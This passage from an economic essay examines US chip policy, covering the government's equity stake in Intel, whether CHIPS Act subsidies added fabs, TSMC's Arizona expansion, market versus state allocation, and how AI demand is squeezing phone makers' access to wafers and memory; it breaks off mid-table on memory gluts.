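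The government's stake may be partly responsible for this. *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* (Lincicome, 2026) cites an estimate by the Cato Institute, Lincicome's employer, that Intel would have been worth $268 billion less in August if its shares had only kept pace with the chip industry. It attributes a good part of the difference to political favour. If that is right, the stake helped Intel raise money for its fabs, partly at the expense of investors who bought at $95 and had lost 37% by 2 December.

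### The case for owning shares

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the exchange as fair to taxpayers, saying "We should get an equity stake for our money" in an interview quoted by Fortune (2025). Shares do give taxpayers part of any gain, without the upper limit in the profit-sharing rule. But shares can rise for reasons unrelated to the subsidised projects, whereas profit sharing would have paid out only if those projects did well.

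Governments can also lose money on shares. From 2008 the United States put nearly $50 billion into General Motors for about 60% of the company and lost roughly $10 billion, according to Price and Liedtke. That risk is a good objection to buying shares with new money, but a weak one to the Intel exchange, because a government does not expect to get a grant back. Even if Intel's shares became worthless, taxpayers would have lost only the conditions attached to the grant. A loss on shares also does not prove that a policy failed, since General Motors survived and kept making cars.

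Lincicome calls the taxpayers' gain an illusion, because the government would have to sell its shares to collect it and private investors would then abandon Intel too. The agreement has allowed sales since late August 2026, through offerings spread among many investors. The government could sell, but its stake is nearly twice as large as Intel's own August offering, so the sale would probably take several years, as it did with General Motors.

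Supporters also argue that the deal keeps Intel from selling its foundry business. Several former directors had urged Intel to separate it from chip design, and Intel is the only American company that develops and makes leading-edge processors in the United States. The government holds a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. If Intel's share of the foundry business falls below 51%, the government can buy another 240.5 million Intel shares, about 5% of the company, at $20 each. At the price on 2 December, this would cost Intel's shareholders about

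240.5 million × ($59.68 − $20) = $9.5 billion

The cost would have been only $1.2 billion on the day of the deal, so the higher share price has made the warrant a much stronger deterrent. A buyer that wanted the foundry badly enough could still cover it. The warrant expires in August 2030, perhaps before the Ohio fabs open, and Intel can also avoid it by keeping 51% of the foundry, even if it builds nothing.

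Some of this protection replaced a condition of Intel's 2024 grant, which required Intel to keep at least 50.1% of the foundry business if it made that business a separate private company. It is also not obvious that a sale would reduce American capacity, since a new owner with more customers might fill the fabs better than Intel has.

### The case against

ITIF objects that taking shares defeats the purpose of a grant. It estimates that building a fab in Asia costs about 30% less than in the United States, and Congress created the grants to narrow that gap. If a company receives a $2 billion grant towards a $20 billion fab, its owners have to find only $18 billion. But if the government takes $2 billion of new shares in return, the owners have in effect raised the money by selling part of the company, which they could also have done to build in Asia.

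ITIF is right in principle, but Intel can still claim the 35% tax credit, which is worth much more than the grant and costs it no shares. ITIF also warned that the dilution of existing shareholders would make it harder or more expensive for Intel to sell shares in future. A year later Intel sold them for more than four times the price the government had paid, though the AI boom may have hidden some of the harm. (The sale diluted the government too, probably to a little under 9% of Intel.)

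Lincicome's main concern is favouritism. In August 2025 Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, visited the White House to ask for a tariff exemption, and Trump and Lutnick reportedly pressed him to have Intel make Apple's chips. Apple got the exemption. In June 2026 Trump announced a deal between Apple and Intel, which was still unconfirmed when Lincicome wrote in August. Nvidia and SpaceX also announced agreements with Intel, reportedly under similar pressure.

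Lincicome counts this as a drawback of ownership, but it is also the most plausible way ownership could increase capacity. Intel's foundry has less than 5% of the world market, according to The Next Web, and large orders would reduce the risk of building more fabs. Shapiro had told Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. But if Intel's process is worse than TSMC's for a particular chip, a customer that orders from Intel anyway gets a worse product, and TSMC loses an order it had earned. A subsidy for buying American-made chips could also bring in orders, and its cost would be visible in the budget.

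The Commerce Department has a further conflict of interest because it holds Intel's shares and also regulates Intel's competitors. Commerce issues export licences for chips, and in August 2025 the administration was requiring AMD, which competes with Intel in processors, to hand over 15% of its revenue from chip sales in China in exchange for licences. Samsung and TSMC compete with Intel for foundry orders and hold CHIPS grants that Commerce pays in stages. Commerce could make its stake more valuable by treating any of these companies badly. It had not publicly cut any of the grants by July 2026, but a competitor would find it hard to prove that a slow licence or a late payment was meant to help Intel.

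The government's promise to be a passive shareholder does little to remove its conflict of interest. The administration did not need any votes to get its stake, because it already controlled Intel's unpaid grants and the rules the company operates under. It still controls those rules, and it now has a financial interest in how Intel does. Intel, which made 76% of its 2024 sales outside the United States, warned investors that foreign governments might impose extra restrictions on a company partly owned by Washington.

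The deal may also be unlawful. Lincicome notes that the CHIPS Act does not expressly allow the government to own shares. Pollard and Brown report that Commerce relied on its "other transaction authority", a power to make agreements that are neither ordinary grants nor purchases. Intel warned that a court, Congress or a later administration could find the deal void. In the lawsuit that revealed the documents, the shareholder Richard Paisner alleges that the board "caved to the government's extortion". Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

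### Other awards and later equity deals

Intel's award was one of many that the administration wanted to change. In March 2025 Trump set up an office in the Commerce Department to negotiate better CHIPS deals. Lutnick's standard was a grant of "4% or less" of a project's value, but only two of the 40 projects had grants of 5% or less, according to the Congressional Research Service.

A company can meet Lutnick's standard by accepting a smaller grant or by promising to invest more. Samsung, which has a grant of about $4.7 billion for a $37 billion project, would have to give up $3.2 billion or raise its planned investment to about $118 billion. TSMC and Micron both promised to invest more, and Micron's grant even went up by $275 million. The extra fabs may be ten years away, so Commerce would protect taxpayers better by holding back part of a grant until the company has built them.

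Commerce has not asked every grant recipient for shares. GlobalFoundries said in August 2025 that the government had taken no stake in it. Most of the later deals involve companies seeking new money. In December 2025 Commerce signed a letter of intent to put up to $150 million into xLight, a start-up developing a light source for EUV machines. Its executive chairman is Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive. In January 2026 Commerce offered USA Rare Earth $277 million and a loan of up to $1.3 billion from CHIPS funds, also in return for shares. By August 2026, Lincicome counted 31 government equity deals across several industries, including more than a dozen between Commerce and chip and quantum computing companies under the CHIPS Act. Some of these are non-binding letters of intent.

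Asking for shares at the start is easier to defend than asking for them in exchange for a grant the government has already promised. A new applicant knows the terms and can refuse them, and a start-up would probably have to sell shares to someone anyway. Intel had already planned its projects and spent billions on them under different terms. Other chipmakers now have less reason to trust that a grant agreement will outlast the administration that signed it, and a new fab can easily take longer to build than a four-year presidential term.

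Lincicome wants Congress to set firm terms for selling the stakes. A defence bill pending in August 2026 would instead explicitly authorise the Pentagon to buy shares in companies, subject to some limits. By then, Congress had set no general rules on which companies an administration could buy into, what it had to disclose or when it had to sell.

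## Whether subsidies add factories that would not have been built

A subsidy increases the supply of chips only if the company would otherwise have built less. Economists call the extra part additionality:

additional investment = investment with the subsidy − investment without it

Companies announce how much they plan to invest, but nobody can observe how much they would have invested without subsidies. The $825 billion of American chip investment announced since 2022 would equal the amount subsidies added only if companies would have built nothing without public money and go on to build everything they have announced.

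The public cost of each additional fab depends on how many subsidized fabs would have been built anyway. Suppose ten $20 billion fabs each receive $7.8 billion in grants and tax credits, as in the earlier example with a 4% grant. If none would have been built without the subsidies, the public pays $7.8 billion for each additional fab. If six would have been built anyway, the public pays $78 billion for four additional fabs, or $19.5 billion each, almost the full price of a fab.

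The announcement dates do not show whether companies would have built the factories without subsidies. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and Intel announced two more in March 2021, before the CHIPS Act became law in August 2022. But federal officials were already negotiating with chipmakers, and a bill introduced in the Senate in June 2020 proposed $52 billion of support. Companies may have started early because they expected subsidies.

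### The cost gap

Fabs cost more in the United States than in Asia, so a subsidy could change where a company builds. *Government Incentives and US Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2020) estimated that building a fab and running it for ten years costs 37% to 50% more in the United States than in China, and about 30% more than in Singapore, South Korea or Taiwan. It attributed 40% to 70% of the gap to government incentives. The consulting firm BCG produced the report jointly with the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members stood to receive the subsidies.

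On these figures, a fab that costs $20 billion over ten years in Taiwan would cost $26 billion in the United States. Incentives would account for $2.4 billion to $4.2 billion of the difference. If $15 billion of the American total were spent on the building and equipment, today's 35% tax credit would return $5.25 billion, most of the $6 billion gap.

A later estimate in TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* suggests that the gap is much smaller, with TSMC paying less than 10% more to process a wafer in Arizona than in Taiwan. Labour is under 2% of the cost, while equipment is well over two-thirds. However, Digital Citizen's *TSMC Says US Chip Fabs Cost Up to Five Times More* reports that TSMC has put the cost of building a fab in the United States at four to five times the cost in Taiwan.

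Both can be right, because a building lasts much longer than the tools inside it. In its November 2026 filing for a possible fab in Brazos County, Texas, which Downing reported, TSMC put the cost at $22.6 billion, including $8.6 billion for everything except tools. If that part costs 4.5 times as much in the US as in Taiwan, the same fab would cost $15.9 billion in Taiwan, and the Texas fab would be 42% more expensive to build. But if the owner spreads the cost of the tools over five years and the rest over 20, the yearly cost in Texas is only about 12% higher. A company with plenty of cash could accept that yearly difference without a 35% credit, whereas one that has trouble raising money would care more about the 42% higher upfront cost.

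Experience affects costs too. TSMC's earlier American fab, WaferTech, took four years to run normally, according to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC overseas fabs a success*. Even then, its profit margin on identical products was 20% to 25% lower than TSMC's in Taiwan. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, later said it had been "extremely naive" to expect similar costs.

Varas and colleagues also forecast how many fabs different subsidies would bring to the United States between 2020 and 2030.

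| Federal programme | New US fabs | Additional fabs | Public cost per additional fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | – | – |
| $20 billion | 14 | 5 | $4 billion |
| $50 billion | 19 | 10 | $5 billion |

Even in the industry's own model, almost half of the fabs built under the larger programme would have been built anyway. The extra $30 billion is also less efficient than the first step, adding only five fabs at $6 billion each. The forecast predates the CHIPS Act, so it cannot show what the Act achieved.

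### Hiring before the law passed

*Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2025; also issued as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in 2026) estimates the law's effect from county employment records covering 2015 to early 2025. It compares the change in chip employment in counties that the law was likely to help with the change in other counties. The difference is an estimate of the law's effect, provided that both groups would have followed the same trend without it.

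| Counties likely to benefit | Comparison counties | Extra chip jobs per county | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 with a chip facility | High-tech counties with no chip facility | 110 | 12.7% |
| 83 with a fab | Counties with chip facilities but no fab | 180 | 11.8% |

Either estimate, multiplied by the number of counties, gives about 15,000 to 16,000 jobs nationwide. Hiring picked up around June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier version of the CHIPS Act, 14 months before the final version was signed. Chipmakers' shares had also risen faster than the market on 19 May, the day after the Senate bill was filed. Erten and colleagues conclude that companies started hiring because they expected the subsidies.

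Chodorow-Reich (2025), in *Comments and Discussion*, points out that the comparison counties had fewer than 3,000 chip workers in total, too few to show much about how chip employment would normally have grown. Both comparisons therefore mostly measure the average rise in counties that already had the industry. The public data also leave out about a quarter of American chip workers, because the statistics agency withholds figures that could identify a single employer. Chodorow-Reich therefore compared national chip employment with employment in other high-tech industries, and still found unusually fast growth from May 2021.

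The global chip shortage could also explain that growth. Erten and colleagues reply that the shortage was already acute by late 2020, several months before hiring rose, and that Canada saw no similar rise. But Canada's chip industry is only about a tenth the size of America's. Germany's has about 70,000 workers, and its employment followed much the same path as in the United States once Chodorow-Reich removed jumps caused by changes in how the statistics office classified factories. That adjustment may not be correct. The study makes it plausible that expected subsidies increased hiring, but 15,000 jobs is probably too high an estimate of their effect.

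In a comment published with the study, the economist Pinelopi Goldberg notes that almost all of the increase in national chip employment had disappeared by February 2025, partly because of layoffs at Intel.

### Arizona's jobs

A newer study, *Where the CHIPS Fall* (Wu and Liu, 2026), covers Maricopa County, the county around Phoenix, where TSMC and Intel have committed about $300 billion. It compares Maricopa with a weighted mix of similar counties that had followed the same employment trend before TSMC broke ground in April 2021, and measures how far the county diverged from that mix through the end of 2025.

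By 2025 the county had about 26,500 more jobs than the comparison predicted, 14,900 in construction and 11,600 at suppliers and related services. Chip manufacturing had about 1,300 fewer jobs than predicted. TSMC had hired more than 3,000 people, but Intel had cut its workforce.

These results show that jobs are a poor measure of chipmaking capacity. The county gained a working leading-edge fab while its chip employment fell behind. American chipmakers invest about $100,000 a year per employee, compared with $16,000 in manufacturing as a whole, so a large increase in output may need few extra workers.

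Wu and Liu calculate that the $14.5 billion in grants cost the public about $550,000 per job, or nearly $1 million per job when $11.2 billion in tax credits is added. Earlier studies of government stimulus found costs of $22,000 to $125,000 per job. The cost per job should fall as more fabs open, because companies had spent less than a quarter of the $300 billion by the end of the study.

The study measures the effect of the fabs, though, not of the subsidies. The cost per job is right only if TSMC and Intel would have built nothing in the county without public money. If half of the 26,500 jobs would have existed anyway, each job the subsidies added cost twice as much, about $1.1 million in grants alone.

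### What earlier subsidies achieved

Governments subsidised chipmaking long before the CHIPS Act. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) found that public support was important in every major chipmaking country, especially in the early years. Taiwan's government established TSMC in 1987, and it is hard to believe that the same company would have appeared otherwise. But subsidies alone seem not to be enough. The paper found no country outside the United States that built up a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. China spends heavily on subsidies, though not unusually so for the size of its market, and has still not reached the leading edge.

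A subsidy may have a lasting effect because chipmakers learn from production. Goldberg and colleagues estimated this from quarterly prices that chip designers paid foundries between 2004 and 2019. In their model, the cost of a wafer falls as experience grows:

cost ∝ (experience)^γ, where γ is negative

A foundry's experience with a generation of chips is its past output of that generation, plus a fraction of its output of other generations and a fraction of other countries' output of the same generation. The estimated learning rate is around 22%, meaning that cost falls by that much each time experience doubles. Two doublings would reduce a $10,000 cost to about $6,100. A subsidy that increases output now can therefore make later production cheaper and keep a fab competitive after the subsidy ends.

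Learning does not by itself justify a subsidy, because a company that keeps the benefit already has a reason to produce more. The case is stronger if the knowledge spreads to other companies, and Goldberg and colleagues found that a good deal of it crosses borders. Toolmakers and chip designers work with several foundries and probably carry some of it from one to another. An American subsidy could therefore also lower costs in Taiwan or South Korea. But Goldberg and colleagues model each country as having a single foundry, and their data end before the AI boom. They have not yet simulated how much capacity any subsidy added.

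### TSMC in Arizona

On 4 December 2026, TSMC added another $100 billion to its planned US investment (Deutscher, 2026, *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*). Its site near Phoenix is now set to have 12 fabs, at least two of them for packaging.

| Date | Announced US investment | TSMC's $6.6 billion grant as a share |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | $65 billion | 10% |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | 4% |
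| July 2026 | $265 billion | 2.5% |
| December 2026 | $365 billion | 1.8% |

The grant cannot directly explain the last $300 billion, because TSMC received no more grant money for promising it. The grant may have mattered for the earlier fabs. According to the Congressional Research Service, TSMC delayed its second Arizona fab by at least a year in January 2024 and cited uncertainty about CHIPS funding as one reason. A company negotiating for a grant has an interest in blaming uncertain funding, but a delay is also costly to the company.

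The tax credit is much more likely than the grant to have added factories, because it grows with every qualifying dollar. If the whole $300 billion qualified, the credit would be worth $105 billion, about 16 times the grant. Much of the plan will probably miss the deadline at the end of 2026 unless Congress extends it. TSMC made its latest announcement at a groundbreaking 27 days before that deadline, so the credit may well have affected the timing, but starting a fab a few months earlier does not increase the number of fabs built.

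Tariffs could affect how much TSMC builds in America as well as when. The US-Taiwan agreement lets TSMC import more chips tariff-free if it builds more capacity there, so it has a reason to keep adding fabs even without a grant. The incentive is weaker for AI accelerators, because chips for American data centres are already exempt from the 25% tariff, but the exemption could end. TSMC also has to consider what an administration that favours tariffs might do next.

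Demand is the simplest explanation for building more fabs. In December 2025 the press reported that TSMC was bringing its second Arizona fab forward from 2028 to 2027, and an executive credited AI demand. Tim Cook, Apple's executive chair, said at the groundbreaking that the Arizona fab already open would pass 100 million Apple chips by the end of the year. But demand does not explain why TSMC would build in Arizona when it has cheaper sites and more experienced workers in Taiwan.

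TSMC most likely expanded because of demand, and put more of the expansion in Arizona because of American policy. The evidence isn't enough to separate the effect of the credit from that of the tariffs, because both became stronger while AI demand was rising. The effects would be easier to separate if TSMC kept adding American fabs after the credit expired or the tariff threat faded. Most of the $365 billion is still only planned, and TSMC can slow it down.

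### Projects that public money did not keep on schedule

Other companies won large awards and still fell behind schedule. The table gives the reasons stated by the companies or local officials where the Congressional Research Service reports them, and reasons from press reports otherwise.

| Project | First target | Revised target | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | 2024 | 2025 (as of December 2023) | Slow CHIPS funding |
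| Micron, Clay, New York | 2028 | Third quarter of 2030 | Shortages of labour and supplies, environmental review |
| Intel, New Albany, Ohio | 2026 | 2030 | Weak demand |
| Amkor packaging plant, Peoria, Arizona | 2027 | 2028 | A larger project on a new site |

Samsung's delay is some evidence that subsidies matter, because the company reportedly pressed the government to pay sooner. GlobalFoundries committed to a second fab in Malta, New York, in July 2021, but local media reported that it was waiting for the CHIPS Act to pass before submitting construction plans. These companies may have needed the money, or they may have held back fabs they would have built anyway in order to get it. In the second case, the promise of a subsidy delayed construction.

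Intel won the largest grant, but still warned in July 2025 that it might cancel the Ohio project if it could not find more customers. A subsidy lowers the number of wafers a fab has to sell to break even, but Intel still needed buyers. TSMC, which had customers waiting, brought a fab forward under the same programme.

More money alone could not speed up Micron's fab. Its site includes more than 200 acres of wetlands, which required an environmental review, and construction started only in January 2026. Micron said it had based the new schedule on how long other fabs had taken, including TSMC's in Arizona. Subsidising many fabs at once can make such delays worse if the fabs compete for the same electricians and equipment installers.

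### More chips in the world, or the same chips elsewhere

A subsidy can add a fab in the United States without adding one to the world total. If a credit persuades TSMC to build in Arizona instead of Tainan, America gains a fab and Taiwan loses one, but the world's supply of compute stays the same. Varas and colleagues likewise treat growth in world capacity as fixed, and forecast how much of it the United States could attract. They estimate that a $50 billion programme would raise the US share of new capacity still open to competition from 6% to 24%.

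EMSNow's *America Projected to Triple Semiconductor Manufacturing Capacity by 2032* reports a later industry projection that American capacity would grow by 203% between 2022 and 2032, while the American share of world capacity would rise only from 10% to 14%. Together, these figures imply that world capacity would grow by about 116%. American capacity would also grow by 116% if the country kept its 10% share, so a little over half of the projected American growth would come from the growth of the whole industry and the rest from a larger share. The part due to policy could be bigger, because the American share had been falling for decades, from 37% in 1990, and might have kept falling without the policy.

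Chodorow-Reich suggests that the chip shortage may have required new capacity somewhere, and that the promise of subsidies may have ensured that companies built it in the United States. The AI boom could be having the same effect on TSMC's plans.

In the near term, toolmakers' output limits how much a subsidy can add to world chip supply. While lithography machines are scarce, sending one to Arizona means another fab has to wait. By 2030 toolmakers could have expanded, and a subsidy might then increase world supply by making companies more willing to risk weak demand. A 35% credit greatly lowers the utilisation at which a fab breaks even, which could persuade a cautious company to build another. This effect is likely to be larger for a company such as Rapidus, which would struggle to build at all without public money, than for TSMC.

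Moving capacity can still be worth paying for. The main aims of the CHIPS Act were national security and a more reliable supply, and a fab in Arizona could keep working if a war or earthquake stopped production in Taiwan. But spreading production out raises costs. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), the global division of labour makes chips 35% to 65% cheaper than they would be if each region made everything for itself. The CHIPS Act stops far short of that kind of self-sufficiency, and Arizona's fabs still depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese suppliers.

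## The case for letting investors decide where chip money goes

It is hard to tell how many fabs subsidies really add, and many economists would rather governments stopped trying. They think investors should decide which chip factories to build. Their argument has four premises:

1. Knowledge about how many chips people will want, and of what kind, is scattered among thousands of companies. Prices bring it together better than officials can.
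2. People who risk their own money judge a project more carefully than people who spend someone else's.
3. A private investment that fails comes to an end when its owners run out of money or patience. A failed government programme can continue for as long as it has political support.
4. High profits attract rivals, so a shortage leads to more supply without anyone ordering it.

If all four are true, investors will usually put money into the fabs people need most, and a government that redirects the money will waste some of it. The chip shortage of 2026 is a good test, because private companies made most of the decisions that led to it.

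### What a chipmaker can learn from prices

Economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) is the classic account of how prices bring knowledge together. In his example, if a source of tin disappears or someone finds a profitable new use for it, the price rises, and buyers everywhere use less tin or switch to substitutes. Hardly any of them need to know why it has become scarce. A planning office would have to collect the same knowledge in the form of statistics, which leave out the local details that matter for a particular decision.

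Memory chips in 2026 behaved much like tin. AI data centres bought more of them, the price rose, and phone makers cut back on cheap models. The higher price also made standard memory more profitable. By March 2026 its profit margins had nearly caught up with those on HBM or even passed them, according to Chiam and colleagues. Memory makers therefore had less reason to convert production lines to HBM, and AI companies would probably have to offer more for it in their 2027 contracts.

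Scott Lincicome and Huan Zhu apply Hayek's argument to American policy in the Cato Institute's *Questioning Industrial Policy* (2021). They stress that circumstances change between a policy's design, approval and implementation. In the 1980s, American officials thought that DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, was vital to national security, and they hoped that trade restrictions would bring new American companies into the business. None entered, because American chipmakers were leaving DRAM for microprocessors and specialised chips. The economist Raghuram Rajan similarly objects to recent policies in Project Syndicate's *Industrial Policy’s Deceptive New Clothes*, warning that intervention in private industry disrupts price signals and weakens competition.

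The CHIPS Act illustrates the timing problem. Congress passed it in the summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it could not have planned for the AI boom. But TSMC did not foresee the boom either, even though it had much better access to AI chip buyers.

Hayek's essay is a better guide to running a fab than to building one. He thought the main economic problem was adapting quickly to change, and he was arguing against people who believed that important decisions came only at long intervals, such as when a company builds a factory. The price of a wafer in 2023 reflected demand that year, and AI companies had no market in which to bid for wafers to be delivered in 2026. Some of the knowledge TSMC needed was in the plans of AI developers and cloud companies, but it reached TSMC as forecasts, which customers can make without risking anything. A long-term purchase contract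 would have been much better evidence of future demand.

TSMC also does not auction its wafers. It sets prices, collects forecasts and decides with its customers who gets what. This is a kind of planning. Hayek called planning by organised industries, or monopoly, a "halfway house" between central planning and competition. But he added that when prices are rigid, the forces that would otherwise change them can work through the other terms of a contract. For example, a customer that needs wafers badly can offer a deposit or a longer commitment.

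### Whose money is at risk

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, planned the 2026 budget carefully. He said in January that he had spent three or four months questioning customers and their customers, and that investing carelessly would be "a big disaster to TSMC for sure". The cloud companies told him they had begun arranging electricity five or six years earlier and that TSMC's chips were now the bottleneck. Wei also looked into the supply of turbines, server racks and cooling systems.

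Officials have less reason to be so thorough, because they do not lose money if a fab stands empty. Lincicome and Zhu cite *The Technology Pork Barrel*, a 1991 book by Linda Cohen and colleagues, which points out that a company can judge its projects by sales, costs and profits. A public programme, however, ultimately has to attract more political support than opposition. Cohen and colleagues studied six American programmes from the 1960s and 1970s meant to produce commercial technology, including a supersonic airliner and synthetic fuel from coal. They found only one worthwhile, a satellite programme that the government ended before it was complete. Four others cost billions of dollars and continued long after they had clearly failed.

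A later example in the Cato Institute paper is FutureGen, a clean-coal plant project in Illinois that began in 2003. The government cancelled it in 2008, revived it with money from the 2009 stimulus law and eventually cancelled it again. Barack Obama had been a senator from Illinois and had promised to support clean coal.

These cases show that public programmes can outlive their purpose, but six programmes from half a century ago are a small sample. Lincicome and Zhu also define industrial policy narrowly, as targeted support for domestic manufacturing meant to achieve better commercial results than the market would. This excludes military purchases and basic research, so the government gets no credit for its part in the early internet, which is reasonable because nobody in government had planned a commercial internet. But TSMC seems to fit the definition, because Taiwan's government founded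 it to build up a domestic chip industry. Lincicome and Zhu think accounts of Asian successes are exaggerated, which is hard to defend in TSMC's case, although one great success does not mean the next subsidy is likely to succeed.

In *Made in America*, his testimony to Congress, Lincicome (2024) warned that politicians would be tempted to keep failing chip projects alive with more subsidies and protection. But some of the projects he cited ended quickly. SkyWater, an American foundry, dropped its plans for a $1.8 billion investment in Indiana after it failed to win CHIPS money.

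Private failures can last a long time too. Intel's foundry business had an operating loss of about $7 billion in 2023 and more than $13 billion in 2024, and Intel kept it going with profits from its processors. Intel's shareholders may be right to wait, since a foundry needs years to win customers. But closing the foundry will be politically harder now that the government owns part of Intel.

### Why TSMC built too little for 2026

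TSMC's spending fell in the first two years after the release of ChatGPT and did not pass its 2022 peak until 2025.

| Year | TSMC's capital expenditure | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $36.3 billion | – |
| 2023 | $30.4 billion | −16% |
| 2024 | $29.8 billion | −2% |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion | +37% |
| 2026 (planned) | $60–64 billion | about +50% |

The cuts looked sensible at the time. The phone and computer markets were weak, and TSMC's sales fell by about 9% in dollars in 2023. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, argues that TSMC was being "extremely rational". A foundry that builds too much bears the cost for years, so it makes sense to risk missing some sales to avoid an empty fab.

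But Thompson points out that TSMC passed the risk on to its customers, above all the hyperscalers. In their earnings calls in late 2025, executives at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta all said they had more demand for AI computing than they could meet. The companies lost sales because they could not get enough chips. Lost sales are harder to see than an empty fab, and they will not bankrupt a hyperscaler, but Thompson thinks they could reach hundreds of billions of dollars by the end of the decade.

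The $28 billion fab from the earlier example can show how a careful investor builds too little. It made $1.6 billion a year when full and lost $2.7 billion at 40% utilisation. Suppose these are the only two possible outcomes, and p is the chance that the fab will be full. The foundry expects to make money only if

p × $1.6 billion > (1 − p) × $2.7 billion

which requires p to be above 63%. Now suppose that its customers would earn an extra $5 billion a year from the chips if demand were high. For the foundry and its customers together, the investment is worthwhile if

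p × $6.6 billion > (1 − p) × $2.7 billion

which requires p to be only above 29%. If the chance is 50%, the foundry is right not to build, even though the industry as a whole would gain about $2 billion a year on average. People who risk their own money do judge carefully, but they judge the risk to themselves.

Thompson believes that only competition will make TSMC take more risk. When the hyperscalers ask TSMC to build more, they are asking it to accept a risk it has already declined. If Samsung or Intel were a real alternative, TSMC would risk losing customers for good, so it would invest more. The rival's fabs would also add to the supply. However, Samsung and Intel cannot become real alternatives without large orders from the companies that now rely on TSMC, and each of those companies has a good reason to stay with TSMC because switching foundries is slow and risky.

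Thompson is probably right about TSMC's incentives, but contracts could change them as well as competition. In the example with a 50% chance, customers could promise to pay the foundry $1.1 billion a year if demand disappointed. The foundry would then break even on average. The promise would cost customers an expected $0.55 billion a year, and they would expect to gain $2.5 billion. Take-or-pay contracts do roughly this. But the hyperscalers often buy their chips through designers such as Nvidia, so several companies would have to agree on who carries the risk.

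Competition would not necessarily prevent a shortage either. Three companies compete to make HBM and most of the world's standard memory, yet memory was also very scarce in 2026.

There are some signs of the rivalry Thompson wants. Chiam and colleagues report that Samsung has won work from Nvidia and work on two Tesla chips, although Tesla is also developing versions of both chips with TSMC. Amazon and Google have begun using Intel's packaging for some of their accelerators. According to 张, Wei told analysts in October that TSMC did not intend to leave business to others. Competition may have encouraged TSMC's expansion, but strong demand would explain it just as well.

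### Who gets the wafers

Phones and personal computers were the main users of N3 when TSMC began selling it in 2023. AI is now displacing them. In Chiam and colleagues' model, AI uses just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These figures include general-purpose processors and network chips for data centres as well as accelerators. Part of the change is voluntary, because phone makers were already planning to move to N2, but the shortage of N3 wafers is speeding up the move.

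Chiam and colleagues estimate that shifting 5% of the 437,000 N3 wafers meant for phone makers in 2026 to AI chips would produce about 100,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators or 300,000 more of Google's TPU v7 chips.

These figures help explain why AI companies win the bidding. The earlier estimate of 700,000 Rubins from a quarter of the phone wafers is about 6.4 per wafer. If the same wafer could make 500 phone processors, each Rubin would replace nearly 80 of them. At $200 each, those phone processors would sell for about $16,000, while an accelerator sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Part of the accelerator's price pays for memory and packaging, but Nvidia can still afford to pay much more for a wafer than a phone company can.

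Makers of cheap phones compete with AI data centres for memory, but not with Nvidia for TSMC's wafers, because cheap phones do not use N3 processors. On 2 December 2026 the market research firm IDC published a forecast of the consequences. Multi-year supply agreements and AI orders now take up about half of the available memory capacity, according to 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026), a Chinese report on the forecast. The table combines the report's figures with the 2027 price in Gangwar (2026), *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*. The earlier prices are calculated from that price using IDC's percentages.

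| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| Average price | about $455 | about $585 | $682 |
| Phones under $200 | 533 million | – | about 180 million |

IDC expects yearly phone shipments to fall by 314 million over two years, and shipments of phones under $200 to fall by about 353 million. Shipments of more expensive phones would therefore rise slightly, from about 734 million to 773 million. Some of these will be models that used to cost less than $200, so their buyers will pay more for much the same phone. Other people will keep an old phone or go without. IDC expects iPhone shipments to fall by only 2.8% in 2027, compared with 15.8% for Android phones, which include nearly all the cheap ones.

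The average phone price rises by half in two years, but that overstates the increase for a typical buyer. As GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) explains, the average goes up when cheap phones disappear, even if no other price changes. If phones under $200 cost $130 on average, the change in the mix alone would raise the overall average from $455 to about $585, accounting for more than half of the increase.

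IDC's forecasts have also changed a good deal. In August, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) forecast a bigger fall for 2026 than IDC now expects, and the December forecast for cheap phones in 2027 is 105 million lower than the previous one. But shipments in the third quarter were already 22% lower than a year earlier, the largest fall on record, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026).

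One weakness in the case for leaving allocation to prices is that a buyer's bid depends on how much money they have as well as how much they need the product. A family that cannot afford another $50 for its only phone may need the memory more than a data centre does, but it cannot outbid one.

Defenders of markets rightly object that capping the price of memory would not produce more chips and would give memory makers less reason to build fabs. A government worried about poor phone buyers could give them money instead, which would be a better policy. Where governments don't do this, people who lose access to cheap phones get no compensation.

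The fall in phone sales will not free up many chips for AI either. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% cut in shipments of consumer devices would release memory equal to about 7% of all DRAM demand, or nearly 80% of this year's HBM demand. But HBM needs about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, so the freed capacity would meet only about a quarter of that HBM demand. The cheapest phones also contain less memory than the average device. The effect on N3 wafers may be smaller still, because most phones with N3 processors are expensive models, which people are still buying.

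### Whether caution prevents gluts

Supporters of market allocation can reply that investors did respond to the shortage. TSMC's planned spending for 2026 is about twice what it spent in 2024. The company expects to spend considerably more in 2026–2028 than in the previous three years, according to 박. It spent about $101 billion in those previous three years. If it spends $62 billion in 2026 and analysts' average forecast of $75 billion in 2027, it will pass that total by the end of 2027.

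They can also point out that caution protects the industry from building too much. Memory makers have done this repeatedly.

| Period | What memory makers did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
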